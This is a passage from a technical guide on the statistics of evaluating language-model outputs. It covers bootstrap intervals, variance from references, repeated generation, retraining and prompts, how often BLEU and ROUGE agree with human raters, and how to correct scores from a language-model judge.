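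They also concluded that the newer LLaMA-3 was better than LLaMA-2 after training, and they chose it for the letters. They report a p-value for the effect of training but not for the gap between the two trained models. If the differences between the models on each case had a standard deviation of 0.10, the average gap would have to exceed 0.07 to be significant on 10 cases. Detecting a true gap of 0.05 with 80% power would take more than 30 cases.

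Lu and colleagues report the clearest case of an inconclusive gain. They trained each model with three sizes of adapter, a small set of added parameters. For the larger model with the smallest adapter, the confidence interval for the ROUGE-1 gain included zero, so they describe the gain as a trend. The same version gained 0.041 in ROUGE-L, possibly because the model learned the order of the template before it learned many new words.

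Lu and colleagues give intervals for the difference between each trained model and its untrained version, but not for differences between trained models. They report that the smaller model with the largest adapter beat the larger model with the smallest adapter, scoring 0.378 ROUGE-L against 0.362. If the answer-by-answer differences between these two had a standard deviation of 0.06, similar to the other comparisons, the gap of 0.016 would be at the threshold of significance. A paired interval for these two models is needed to support the claim that a smaller model can beat a larger one.

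Some of the 54 answers may also depend on each other. Lu and colleagues split exercises with several parts into separate questions, and their bootstrap resamples answers individually. If the test set contains two parts of one exercise, it would be better to resample whole exercises.

Of Eminovic and colleagues' four manually checked systems, the best gave the correct grade for restored blood flow in 59 of 83 reports and the worst in 55, a difference that chance could easily produce. They calculated that a test on paired right-or-wrong results would have 42% to 52% power to detect a gap of 10 percentage points and 75% to 85% power to detect a gap of 15. They therefore treat differences of about 10 points as exploratory.

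Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because the power calculation assumes a paired test, while the study compared the systems with chi-squared tests, which treat the results as independent. With 100 reports and success rates near 68%, an unpaired test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

In the chest X-ray study, Libra's BLEU lead over Maira2 is secure. Libra scored 23.6 (interval 22.9 to 24.4) and Maira2 scored 19.1 (interval 18.4 to 19.8). Wang and colleagues used a paired bootstrap that resamples reports rather than patients, although one patient can contribute several follow-up reports. But this clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 19 (the design effect) to make the 4.5-point gap inconclusive, even without allowing for the gain from pairing. The two systems' diagnosis scores were too close to separate, despite the large test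 set.

A large test set can still contain little information about rare events. Only about 10% of the labelled changes in the follow-up reports were improvements. Libra's F1 score for that category was 22.4, with an interval from 18.9 to 25.8, more than four times as wide as its BLEU interval. An older system, R2Gen, got none of these cases right, so its bootstrap interval was a single point at 0.0.

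In financial reports, a system's score can depend on a few documents. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson, 2023) compared 13 systems on 500 annual reports of British companies. The two best, based on the language models T5 and LED, had ROUGE-2 scores of 0.374 and 0.370. The reference summaries are passages copied from the reports. Both systems predict how the summary begins, and a program then copies the matching passage, so a wrong prediction can lose most of the score for that report.

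Suppose T5 alone found the right passage in 8 reports, LED alone found it in 3, and each wrong passage lowered a report's score by 0.4. If the two systems scored the same on the other 489 reports, T5's average lead would be 0.004. A randomization test would then depend on those 11 reports alone and give a p-value of 0.23.

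## Sources of variation that an interval may leave out

An interval computed by resampling test items estimates how much a score would change with different items. The score could also change if different people wrote the references, the system generated its texts again, its developers retrained it, or the prompt or metric settings were different.

An interval reflects only variation between test items. When a system writes one summary for each of 100 documents, some summaries will turn out better or worse by chance. This adds to the spread of the document scores, so the standard error already includes it. A training run affects all 100 summaries at once. If the run happened to turn out well, all the scores may be higher, but this can't be detected from their spread. The interval therefore leaves out variation between training runs, as well as the effects of prompts and metric settings, which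 also apply to the whole test set.

### The choice of references

One document can have many good summaries with few words in common. *References Matter* measured this on SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, by scoring every human summary against the others for the same article. On a scale of 0 to 100, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for an article were about 35 points apart on average. The scores for different systems' outputs were less than 20 points apart.

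A translation's BLEU score also depends on its wording. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) scored differently worded translations of the same sentence, all with the same meaning. The BLEU scores within such a group typically varied by 7.7 points. Translations of unrelated sentences scored only 16.5 points lower.

Much of this variation averages out over a test set, but enough can remain to change a ranking. *References Matter* drew one reference per document at random, ranked the systems by their average scores, and repeated this 100 times. It compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For ROUGE and BLEU, the average correlation was mostly very weak to moderate, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. BERTScore's rankings were steadier on SummEval but not on a collection of 48 documents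 from 12 genres. On a third collection, which had 489 documents and very short summaries, the average correlation was above 0.7 for every metric.

A tiny change in scores can reorder systems that are nearly equal, so a low correlation does not always mean that the references had a large effect. The two other collections also give weaker evidence than SummEval. Each had only four systems, so swapping two adjacent systems lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67.

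More references per document made the rankings more stable. When ROUGE used only the best-matching reference, it needed 5 to 10 references on SummEval to become as stable as BERTScore with one reference. Averaging over the references worked better, and with more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore.

If a different person wrote each reference, an interval over documents includes the differences between writers. It leaves them out if one person wrote all the references or if every writer followed the same house style. For example, if two radiologists wrote all 200 reference reports in a hospital's test set, the interval does not indicate how the systems would score against other radiologists' reports.

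In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021) bootstrapped intervals for the correlation between BERTScore and expert ratings of the SummEval summaries. Their usual bootstrap resampled the summaries and kept all 11 references for each. When they also resampled the references, the intervals widened by 17% to 18% for coherence and 40% to 42% for relevance, depending on the type of correlation. For factual consistency, they widened by only about 3%. These percentages do not carry over to intervals for an average ROUGE or BERTScore, but they show that the effect can be large for one quality and negligible for another on the same data.

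### Random generation

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same input can produce a different text each time. If a system generates k texts for each of n independent items, the variance of its average score is

between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (n × k)

Between-item variance measures how much the system's expected score differs between items. Within-item variance measures how much the score changes when the system generates a new text for the same item. The standard error is the square root of the sum. Miller gives this formula for scores of any kind, and Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive it for right-or-wrong answers.

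Suppose the between-item variance is 0.02 and the within-item variance is 0.01:

| Items | Generations per item | Texts to generate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0173 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.0158 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.0141 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.0122 |

Doubling the number of items reduces the standard error more than any number of extra generations could, because extra generations reduce only the part that comes from variation within items, while more items also reduce the part that comes from variation between them. However, new items require new references, while extra generations require only computing time.

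With one generation per item, the usual formula s/√n gives the correct standard error of 0.0173, because the item scores have a variance of 0.02 + 0.01. With several generations per item, the formula applies to the n item averages. Treating 1,000 scores from 100 items as independent would give 0.0055, which is far too small.

A common alternative is to run the whole test several times and report the standard deviation between runs, which leaves out the variation between items. In the example, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.010, although the standard error of a single run is 0.0173. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on each benchmark. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than 1 point between runs, but on one benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. These figures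 show how repeatable the scores are on the same questions and do not include the effect of choosing other questions.

### Repeated generations in a comparison

Extra generations can help much more when the aim is to compare two systems. Pairing removes the variation due to difficulty that the systems share, but not the randomness in their outputs, because each system generates its texts independently.

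Suppose both systems have the variances in the example above, and their expected scores have a correlation of 0.9 across items. The between-item variance of the difference is then 0.02 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.004. The within-item variances add up to 0.02, five times as much.

| Items | Generations per item and system | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.0155 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0110 |
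| 100 | 10 | 0.0077 |

Ten generations per item now halve the standard error, while doubling the number of items reduces it by less than a third. More generations also reduce the number of items needed for a given power. In the sample-size formula from the previous section, Miller replaces s² with the between-item variance of the difference plus each system's within-item variance divided by its number of generations. To detect a gap of 0.03 with 80% power, the team would need about 209 items with one generation each, or about 52 with ten.

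Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on right-or-wrong benchmarks and found that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more to the standard error of the gap in scores than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap must be at least about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

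Wang's data contain no ROUGE or BLEU scores, so the balance between within-item and between-item variance may differ for generated text. A right-or-wrong score jumps from 0 to 1 when the answer changes, while rewording a summary usually changes its ROUGE by a smaller amount. A pilot with k generations per item can measure both variances. The within-item variance is the average, over items, of the variance between generations. The between-item variance is the variance of the item averages minus the within-item variance divided by k.

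A model's average score can vary little between runs even when many of its individual answers change. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave one model the same 200 multiple-choice questions in four runs, and the model answered 118 of them correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Such changes largely cancel in the average if they are independent.

Answers generated in the same run may not always be independent. Zhang and colleagues ran each model 50 times on 1,319 arithmetic problems. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best and worst runs were 2.3 points apart, about what independent answers would produce. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 18.6 points apart, compared with about 3 for independent answers. Something probably affected many answers in the same run, and the formula for n items and k generations does not include such effects.

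### Bootstrapping repeated generations

For n items with k generations each, a two-stage bootstrap adds one step to the ordinary bootstrap. After drawing n items with replacement, it draws k generations with replacement from each drawn item. A simpler method skips the second draw and keeps all k generations of every drawn item. In 2026, engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, compared these and other methods on simulated right-or-wrong answers with a true accuracy of 70%. The table shows their results for 200 items, with 2,000 simulated test sets per method.

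| Method | Generations per item | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1 | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Draw items, keep all generations | 5 | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Two-stage bootstrap | 5 | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Draw items, then one generation of each | 5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The two-stage interval is too wide because it counts part of the generation noise twice. The average for each item already contains some luck from its k generations, so drawing whole items reproduces this luck along with the differences between items. The second draw then adds it again. The excess variance is about

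within-item variance × (k − 1) / (n × k²)

This excess was large in the simulation because nearly all the variance was within items. In the earlier single-system example, with ten generations for each of 100 items, the two-stage interval would be only about 2% too wide. Keeping all the generations is still the better default, since it is simpler and gives the correct width in both cases. A bootstrap that resamples documents and then their references can double-count variance in the same way.

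To compare two systems, the program draws items and keeps all of both systems' generations for those items. For BLEU, it can score each of the k runs separately on the drawn sentences and average the k scores.

Indeed also applied the method to real models, comparing two ways of prompting each model on questions in mathematics and biology. Using five generations instead of one narrowed the interval for the gap between the two ways in mathematics by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B, but by 54% for Qwen 3 8B. Indeed recommends starting with three to five generations and using the results to decide whether more would help.

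The scored texts must come from the same procedure that people will use in practice. If a team generates five summaries and scores only the best, it measures a system that includes this selection. Similarly, Indeed's simulation included a case where the most common of five answers counted as the model's answer. The resulting intervals never contained the accuracy of a single answer, because majority voting is more accurate.

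### Turning down the randomness

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, a model should in principle always choose the most probable next word, but its outputs can still vary, for example because of differences in hardware or in how a provider groups requests. All of Indeed's calls to real models used a temperature of zero.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging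 over generations can no longer reduce it.

A lower temperature can also change the expected score. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5% when it always chose the most probable word and averaged 71.1% over 50 random generations. On MuSR, a reasoning test, it scored 24.8% when it always chose the most probable word and averaged 29.0% over random generations. A buyer needs the score at the temperature they will use.

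### Retraining

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the examples. Let τ² be the variance of a system's score over repeated training runs. The variance of the score of one trained version is then

τ² + between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (n × k)

A larger test set does not reduce τ², the variance in scores due to retraining. With the variances from the earlier example, one generation for each of 10,000 items gives a standard error of 0.0017. If τ is 0.01, including retraining variance raises the standard error to 0.0101, about six times as large.

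Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured how much scores vary between optimizer runs for an older type of translation system. The optimizer set the weights of the system's components and could reach different solutions from different random starts. The team ran the optimizer 300 times for each of two Chinese–English systems. The systems averaged 48.4 and 49.9 BLEU, with standard deviations between runs of 0.5 and 0.4.

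Even with a gap of 1.5 BLEU, the p-value depended on which runs the test compared. Comparing a good run of the weaker system with a poor run of the stronger one gave a p-value of 0.25, while comparing a poor run of the weaker system with a good run of the stronger one gave 0.0003. When the team included five random runs of each system in the test and repeated the selection 250 times, 95% of the p-values were between 0.001 and 0.034.

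For two German–English systems 0.2 BLEU apart, the corresponding range was 0.001 to 0.38. The standard deviations between runs were 0.1 and 0.2, so retraining both systems would change the gap by about its own size. Clark and colleagues recommended at least three training runs, and more for small improvements.

Few teams can train a large language model three times from scratch. Researchers instead train smaller models with several random seeds, or compare checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved during training. Wang reports an experiment that applied two training methods to the same starting model and tested the resulting models on the same 500 software problems. The gap between their scores was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

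Checkpoints from one run share its starting point and its data, so they do not show how a complete retraining would turn out. Wang also warns that a curve of scores during training leaves out the variation between questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. Among separately trained models that differed only in their random seeds, he found significant score differences more often than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, but less often on the HellaSwag benchmark.

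Whether retraining matters depends on the claim. A hospital choosing between two finished models will use those exact versions, so it can ignore τ². A claim that one training method is better than another requires several training runs of each, even if the interval over items is very narrow.

### Prompt wording

A prompt template affects every output, so adding test items does not average out its effect. Different models can also respond to the same change in opposite ways. Before its main experiment, Indeed tested a more detailed prompt on a sample of mathematics questions. Accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points overall and by about 15 points for Llama 3 8B, but it fell by about 3% for Qwen 3 8B when that model reasoned step by step.

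Rewording a prompt can reverse a ranking of models. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues on 25 benchmark tasks. On 15 of them, at least two paraphrases of the same prompt produced negatively correlated rankings.

The effect also depends on what the researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divided the variance in open-ended outputs into shares:

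| Source | Quality of the output | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated generation | 11% | 34% |

These shares come from creative tasks and depend on the prompts and models in the study. A summary of a radiology report allows less freedom than a list of creative ideas, so the shares for summaries could be very different.

A team that has settled on a prompt can treat it as part of the system, and the ordinary interval then applies to the model and prompt together. A general claim that one model summarizes better than another needs to be tested with several reasonable prompts. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation this takes by testing each prompt on only some of the items and estimating the missing results with a statistical model. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice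 benchmark, they estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates with as much computation as two full evaluations.

### The metric's own settings

BLEU counts matching words, so its value depends on how a program divides text into words. This step, called tokenization, includes separating punctuation and sometimes splitting compounds. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the outputs of one online translation system in several ways. Only the preparation of the outputs and references changed:

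| Preparation | English to Russian | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Moses, a common tokenizer | 33.3 | 31.2 |
| Moses with compounds split | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| Standard script of the WMT translation competition | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| The same script, ignoring capital letters | 32.8 | 34.2 |

The standard script gives a lower score than Moses for Russian and a higher one for English, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of BLEU into the other.

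If one paper uses Moses and another uses the standard script, identical German–English translations will appear to differ by 1.8 BLEU. No interval reveals this bias, because every bootstrap draw uses the same settings and so contains the same shift. A larger test set narrows the interval around the wrong value. The difference is twice the gap that was enough for significance in the WMT22 evaluation, so readers could easily mistake it for a real improvement.

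Unusual text can produce much larger shifts. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example from glosses, written labels for signs such as "HAMBURG1*". By default, SacreBLEU splits the asterisk from the label and counts it as a word, and matching asterisks then raise the score of one example sentence from 10.18 to 25.61. Scores for contracts and clinical reports may also be sensitive to tokenization, because these texts contain many codes, abbreviations and numbered headings.

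ROUGE programs have similar options, such as stemming, which reduces words to a common root. Lin's example output "police kill the gunman" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.75 against "police killed the gunman". With stemming, "kill" matches "killed" and the score rises to 1. BERTScore depends on the language model that supplies the word vectors. Braun and colleagues used one model for English and another for the other languages, so a difference between their English and German scores could come partly from the models.

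Some newer metrics also give different scores when they are rerun on the same text. Ranum and colleagues' metric uses a language model to write questions about the reference and then checks whether the translation contains the answers. When they repeated the procedure ten times on the same translations, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points. They report that the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences was 7 to 16 times larger, but they measured that uncertainty as half the width of a 95% interval and compared it with a standard deviation. On the same scale, it was about four to eight times larger. Repeating the metric does not measure the systematic errors of a model used as a judge.

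Post released SacreBLEU to make settings consistent. It applies its own tokenization to the outputs and references and prints a short line listing the settings that researchers can copy into their papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) found that papers often omit this line. When the outputs of both systems are available, it is safest to rescore them with the same program and settings.

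## When a significant score difference is not a difference in quality

Suppose system A has a higher average ROUGE-L than system B, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.001. This is good evidence that A would also score higher on other documents of the same kind. It is not yet evidence that A writes better texts, because the test uses only the scores. Whether readers would prefer A's texts depends on how closely ROUGE-L matches their judgment, and measuring that requires human ratings.

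### Trivial gaps become significant on large test sets

If two systems' true average scores differ at all, a large enough test set will make the difference significant. Suppose the gap is 0.002 ROUGE-L, or about one extra matching word in every five 100-word summaries, and the per-document differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the observed gap stays at 0.002, the p-value depends only on the number of documents:

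| Documents | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| 40,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 |

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, showed the same effect with three pairs of translation systems. They drew 50 test sets at each of several increasing sizes. As the sets grew, the average score gap stayed nearly constant while the p-value fell.

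A confidence interval makes such a result easier to interpret than a p-value does. With 10,000 documents, the interval for the gap runs from just above 0 to 0.004, so even its upper end is tiny. Whether a gap of that size matters in practice depends on the smallest worthwhile difference.

A larger test set also does not correct the metric's own errors. Some translation systems generate several candidates and output the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour such systems. Their advantage would persist however many sentences were tested, whether or not readers saw an improvement. The organizers therefore let the human ranking replace the automatic one.

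### How often BLEU and human raters agree

The experiment by Graham and colleagues on the 2012 translation competition also compared the tests' verdicts with those of human raters. Crowd workers rated how well each translation preserved the meaning and how fluent it was. After quality control, each system had more than 1,200 ratings for meaning on average. A significance test on these ratings gave the human verdict for each pair of systems, with fluency as the tie-breaker. With any of the three resampling tests, the results for BLEU at a threshold of 0.05 were:

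| Direction | Pairs of systems | Same verdict as human raters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 66 | 53 (80.3%) | 68.7% to 89.1% |
| English to Spanish | 55 | 34 (61.8%) | 47.7% to 74.6% |

The second interval includes 50%, so Graham and colleagues concluded that BLEU's results for English to Spanish were effectively no better than a coin toss. A stricter threshold of 0.001 did not help, with agreement at 73% for Spanish to English and 60% for English to Spanish. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, although each system appears in 10 or 11 of them.

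In a much larger study at Microsoft, *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) collected 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 translation systems between 2018 and 2021. Paid bilingual annotators compared each translation with the source text, without seeing the reference. The next table shows how often each of four metrics gave the higher score to the system the annotators preferred. ChrF counts matching runs of characters, and COMET is a neural model trained on human ratings.

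| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | Pairs with a significant metric gap | 1,717 pairs with a significant human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| ChrF | 75.6% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 87.9% | 92.2% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Significance testing raises agreement by about ten percentage points for every metric, but a significant BLEU gap still favoured the system that the annotators rated lower in about one pair in six. Some of these disagreements are probably errors in the ratings, because the middle column includes pairs that the annotators barely separated. Rating error is a less likely explanation for the 203 pairs in which the annotators found a significant difference and BLEU favoured the other system. The median BLEU gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, a size that many researchers had considered reliable.

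The annotators found a significant difference in 27% of the pairs whose BLEU difference was not significant, so a non-significant BLEU difference was not good evidence of equal quality either.

Agreement also depended on the type of text. For 78 pairs tested on parliamentary discussions, BLEU agreed with the annotators 61.5% of the time and COMET 93.6%. A hospital or law firm therefore cannot assume that an agreement rate measured on news applies to its own documents.

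### From gap size to agreement

Kocmi and colleagues (2024) extended the Microsoft data to 6,530 pairs and examined how large a metric gap must be before annotators usually agree with it. They sorted the pairs by gap size, computed the agreement rate among the 300 pairs closest to each size, and fitted a smooth curve.

| Agreement with annotators | BLEU gap | ChrF gap | COMET gap (2022 version) |
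|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 | 0.94 |

A gap of 0.9 BLEU, the threshold for statistical significance in the WMT22 evaluation, corresponds to only about 62% agreement on this curve. The test sets differ, but the comparison shows that a statistically significant difference can have little practical significance.

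The table should be used with a significance test, because a gap of 2 BLEU on 100 sentences may be mostly sampling noise, in which case the agreement rate for a 2-point gap does not apply. Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting the gap, the test result and the estimated agreement together.

The rates are also averages over different kinds of comparison. A gain of 2 BLEU matched the annotators' preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues therefore advise against using BLEU or ChrF to compare unrelated systems.

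The 90% figure may be too favourable because of how Microsoft chose systems for rating. The 2021 study found that BLEU agreed with annotators on 99.4% of comparisons between successive internal models, but on 90.7% of comparisons with outside systems. COMET's agreement was about 98% for both. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to annotators, so models that improved in quality but lost BLEU points were missing from the data. The researchers also considered the possibility that the preselected pairs were easy for every metric.

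### How uncertain ROUGE's own track record is

Researchers usually judge a summarization metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings. A system-level correlation compares the systems' average metric scores with their average ratings. A summary-level correlation compares the scores and ratings of the systems' summaries for each document separately, then averages the results. Both are estimated from a limited set of systems and documents, so they need confidence intervals too.

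*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compared three ways of bootstrapping such an interval. One resamples only the documents, another only the systems, and the third both. The paper used three collections of rated summaries: the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC 2008), with 58 systems; SummEval, with 16; and REALSumm, with 25 systems and 100 news articles.

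To test the methods, they split the systems and the documents into random halves. They computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times. The metric was QAEval, which generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. The table gives the results for the three collections in the order listed above. The Fisher formula in the last row is the textbook way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation.

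| Method | System-level correlation | Summary-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Resample documents | 58%, 70%, 68% | 70%, 73%, 62% |
| Resample systems | 76%, 81%, 80% | 72%, 73%, 72% |
| Resample both | 82%, 98%, 94% | 92%, 93%, 88% |
| Fisher formula | 72%, 87%, 85% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both systems and documents, and they take 95% as the ideal rate at which an interval should contain the correlation in the other half. However, that correlation also has sampling error, so by the calculation of Greenland and colleagues described in the first section, a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are often somewhat too wide, possibly because it counts some noise twice, as the two-stage bootstrap does. Resampling only documents gives intervals that are too narrow by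 either standard. Resampling both is still the safer choice for a metric that people will use on new systems and documents.

The resulting intervals are wide. For ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation with human ratings, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008 and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. A Kendall correlation of τ means the metric and the raters order about (1 − τ)/2 of the system pairs differently. That is roughly 13% to 26% of pairs on TAC 2008, and Deutsch and colleagues report 9% to 54% on SummEval, although they consider the extremes unlikely.

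To find out which metrics were better than ROUGE, they used a permutation test that randomly swaps two metrics' scores for individual summaries. They first checked the test's power by comparing ROUGE-1 with a damaged version that used only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the damage more often than the bootstrap, while Williams' test, a standard choice in machine translation research, had almost no power.

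On TAC 2008 and SummEval, QAEval and BERTScore had significantly higher system-level correlations than other metrics, and the difference between the two was not significant. No metric besides these two consistently beat every version of ROUGE. BERTScore was the best metric at the summary level. QAEval's advantage over ROUGE-2 on TAC 2008 disappeared with rank correlations.

On REALSumm, the ROUGE versions did well, and S3, which beat most other metrics, includes ROUGE scores. REALSumm and SummEval draw on the same news collection, but REALSumm chose summaries across the range of metric scores, while SummEval chose them at random. A deliberate mix of good and bad summaries is probably easier for a metric to rank.

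### What a typical ROUGE gain is worth

Correlations over all pairs of systems include many easy comparisons. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at the comparisons that researchers actually make. In the papers they surveyed, new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on the CNN/DailyMail news collection, on a scale of 0 to 100. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the correlation between the ROUGE-1 ranking and the human ranking was close to zero:

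| Collection | All pairs | Pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Sampling error in ROUGE cannot explain this. The scores came from all 11,490 test articles, and with that many, rankings hardly change when the articles are resampled. If the per-article differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of a gap is 0.09 points, and a gap of 0.5 points has a p-value below one in a million. Such a gain would pass any significance test but is almost no help in predicting which system human raters would prefer.

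The two correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. SummEval has 120 pairs of systems, and about 24 were less than 0.5 points apart. A correlation of 0.08 on 24 pairs amounts to 13 agreements and 11 disagreements. If the pairs were independent, the true agreement rate could be from about 35% to 72%.

The human rankings were unstable too, because raters had judged only 100 articles per collection. Some close pairs may have been equally good, in which case no metric could have predicted which one the raters happened to put first. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not support a definite conclusion, and call for more human ratings of close pairs. BERTScore did better on the closest fifth of SummEval pairs, but its correlation there was still only 0.42, compared with 0.77 on all pairs.

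ROUGE generally ranked systems correctly when their scores differed by 5 to 10 points. Most of its apparent agreement with human raters comes from these easy pairs. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found a similar problem in translation, where a few unusually good or bad systems can make a metric look much more reliable than it is.

### Evidence from newer systems

All these results come from systems that predate today's language models. Graham and colleagues studied systems from 2012, and the summarizers in the three collections date from 2008 to about 2020. Even the 2024 study by Kocmi and colleagues included almost no systems that used large language models. In that study, BLEU agreed with the annotators on 73.9% of pairs from 2019 to 2021 but on 61.3% from 2022 and 2023, and COMET's 2020 version fell from 82.9% to 73.2%. Agreement may have fallen because the newer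 systems were closer in quality, but the range of topics and the rating procedure had also changed.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question but do not repeat the comparison of gap sizes with human verdicts. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) had experts rate language models' translations of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. On one text, nearly all translations were good (average quality score 95.2, standard deviation 4.8), and no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. On the other, quality varied widely (average 79.9, standard deviation 26.2), and BERTScore had a correlation of 0.85. The study concludes that the metrics can detect bad translations but cannot rank good ones. A narrow range of quality lowers any correlation, so this pattern would appear even if the metric's errors were the same size on both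 texts. It is still a problem for anyone comparing two strong models, since both will usually produce good texts.

Faulty references add another source of error. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems using clean references and again after introducing faults into those references. Five of the seven types of fault reversed the order of at most two of the 36 system pairs, but swapping names or other entities reversed eight pairs with ChrF and eight with BERTScore. The study compared these rankings with the clean-reference ranking, not a human ranking, so it measures only sensitivity to bad references.

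### Correcting the scores of a language-model judge

Many researchers now ask a language model to judge each output instead of comparing it with a reference. Judges make mistakes as well, but when the verdict is simply "acceptable" or "not acceptable", human ratings make it possible to correct for them. The correction needs two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable texts that the judge accepts.
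- Specificity is the share of unacceptable texts that the judge rejects.

If θ is the true share of acceptable texts, the judge accepts a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 70% of a system's reports. The corrected score is (0.70 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

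The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If 30% of a system's reports were acceptable, the same judge would accept 41%. With these rates, the raw score is too high when the true share of acceptable reports is below two thirds and too low when it is above.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval for the corrected score. In practice, the team estimates sensitivity from m₁ texts that people accepted and specificity from m₀ texts that people rejected. Errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected score, whose variance is approximately

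[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n is the number of texts the judge scored. The table applies this formula to the example, with n = 1,000 and m₀ = m₁ = 100. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples.)

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
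| Corrected, treating the two rates as exact | 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Corrected, including the error in the two rates | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.79 |

An interval that ignores the error in the two rates is only about half as wide as it should be. Scoring more texts with the judge would not help much, because the 200 human ratings limit the precision. Even with an unlimited number of texts, an interval that accounts for the error would run from 0.65 to 0.78.

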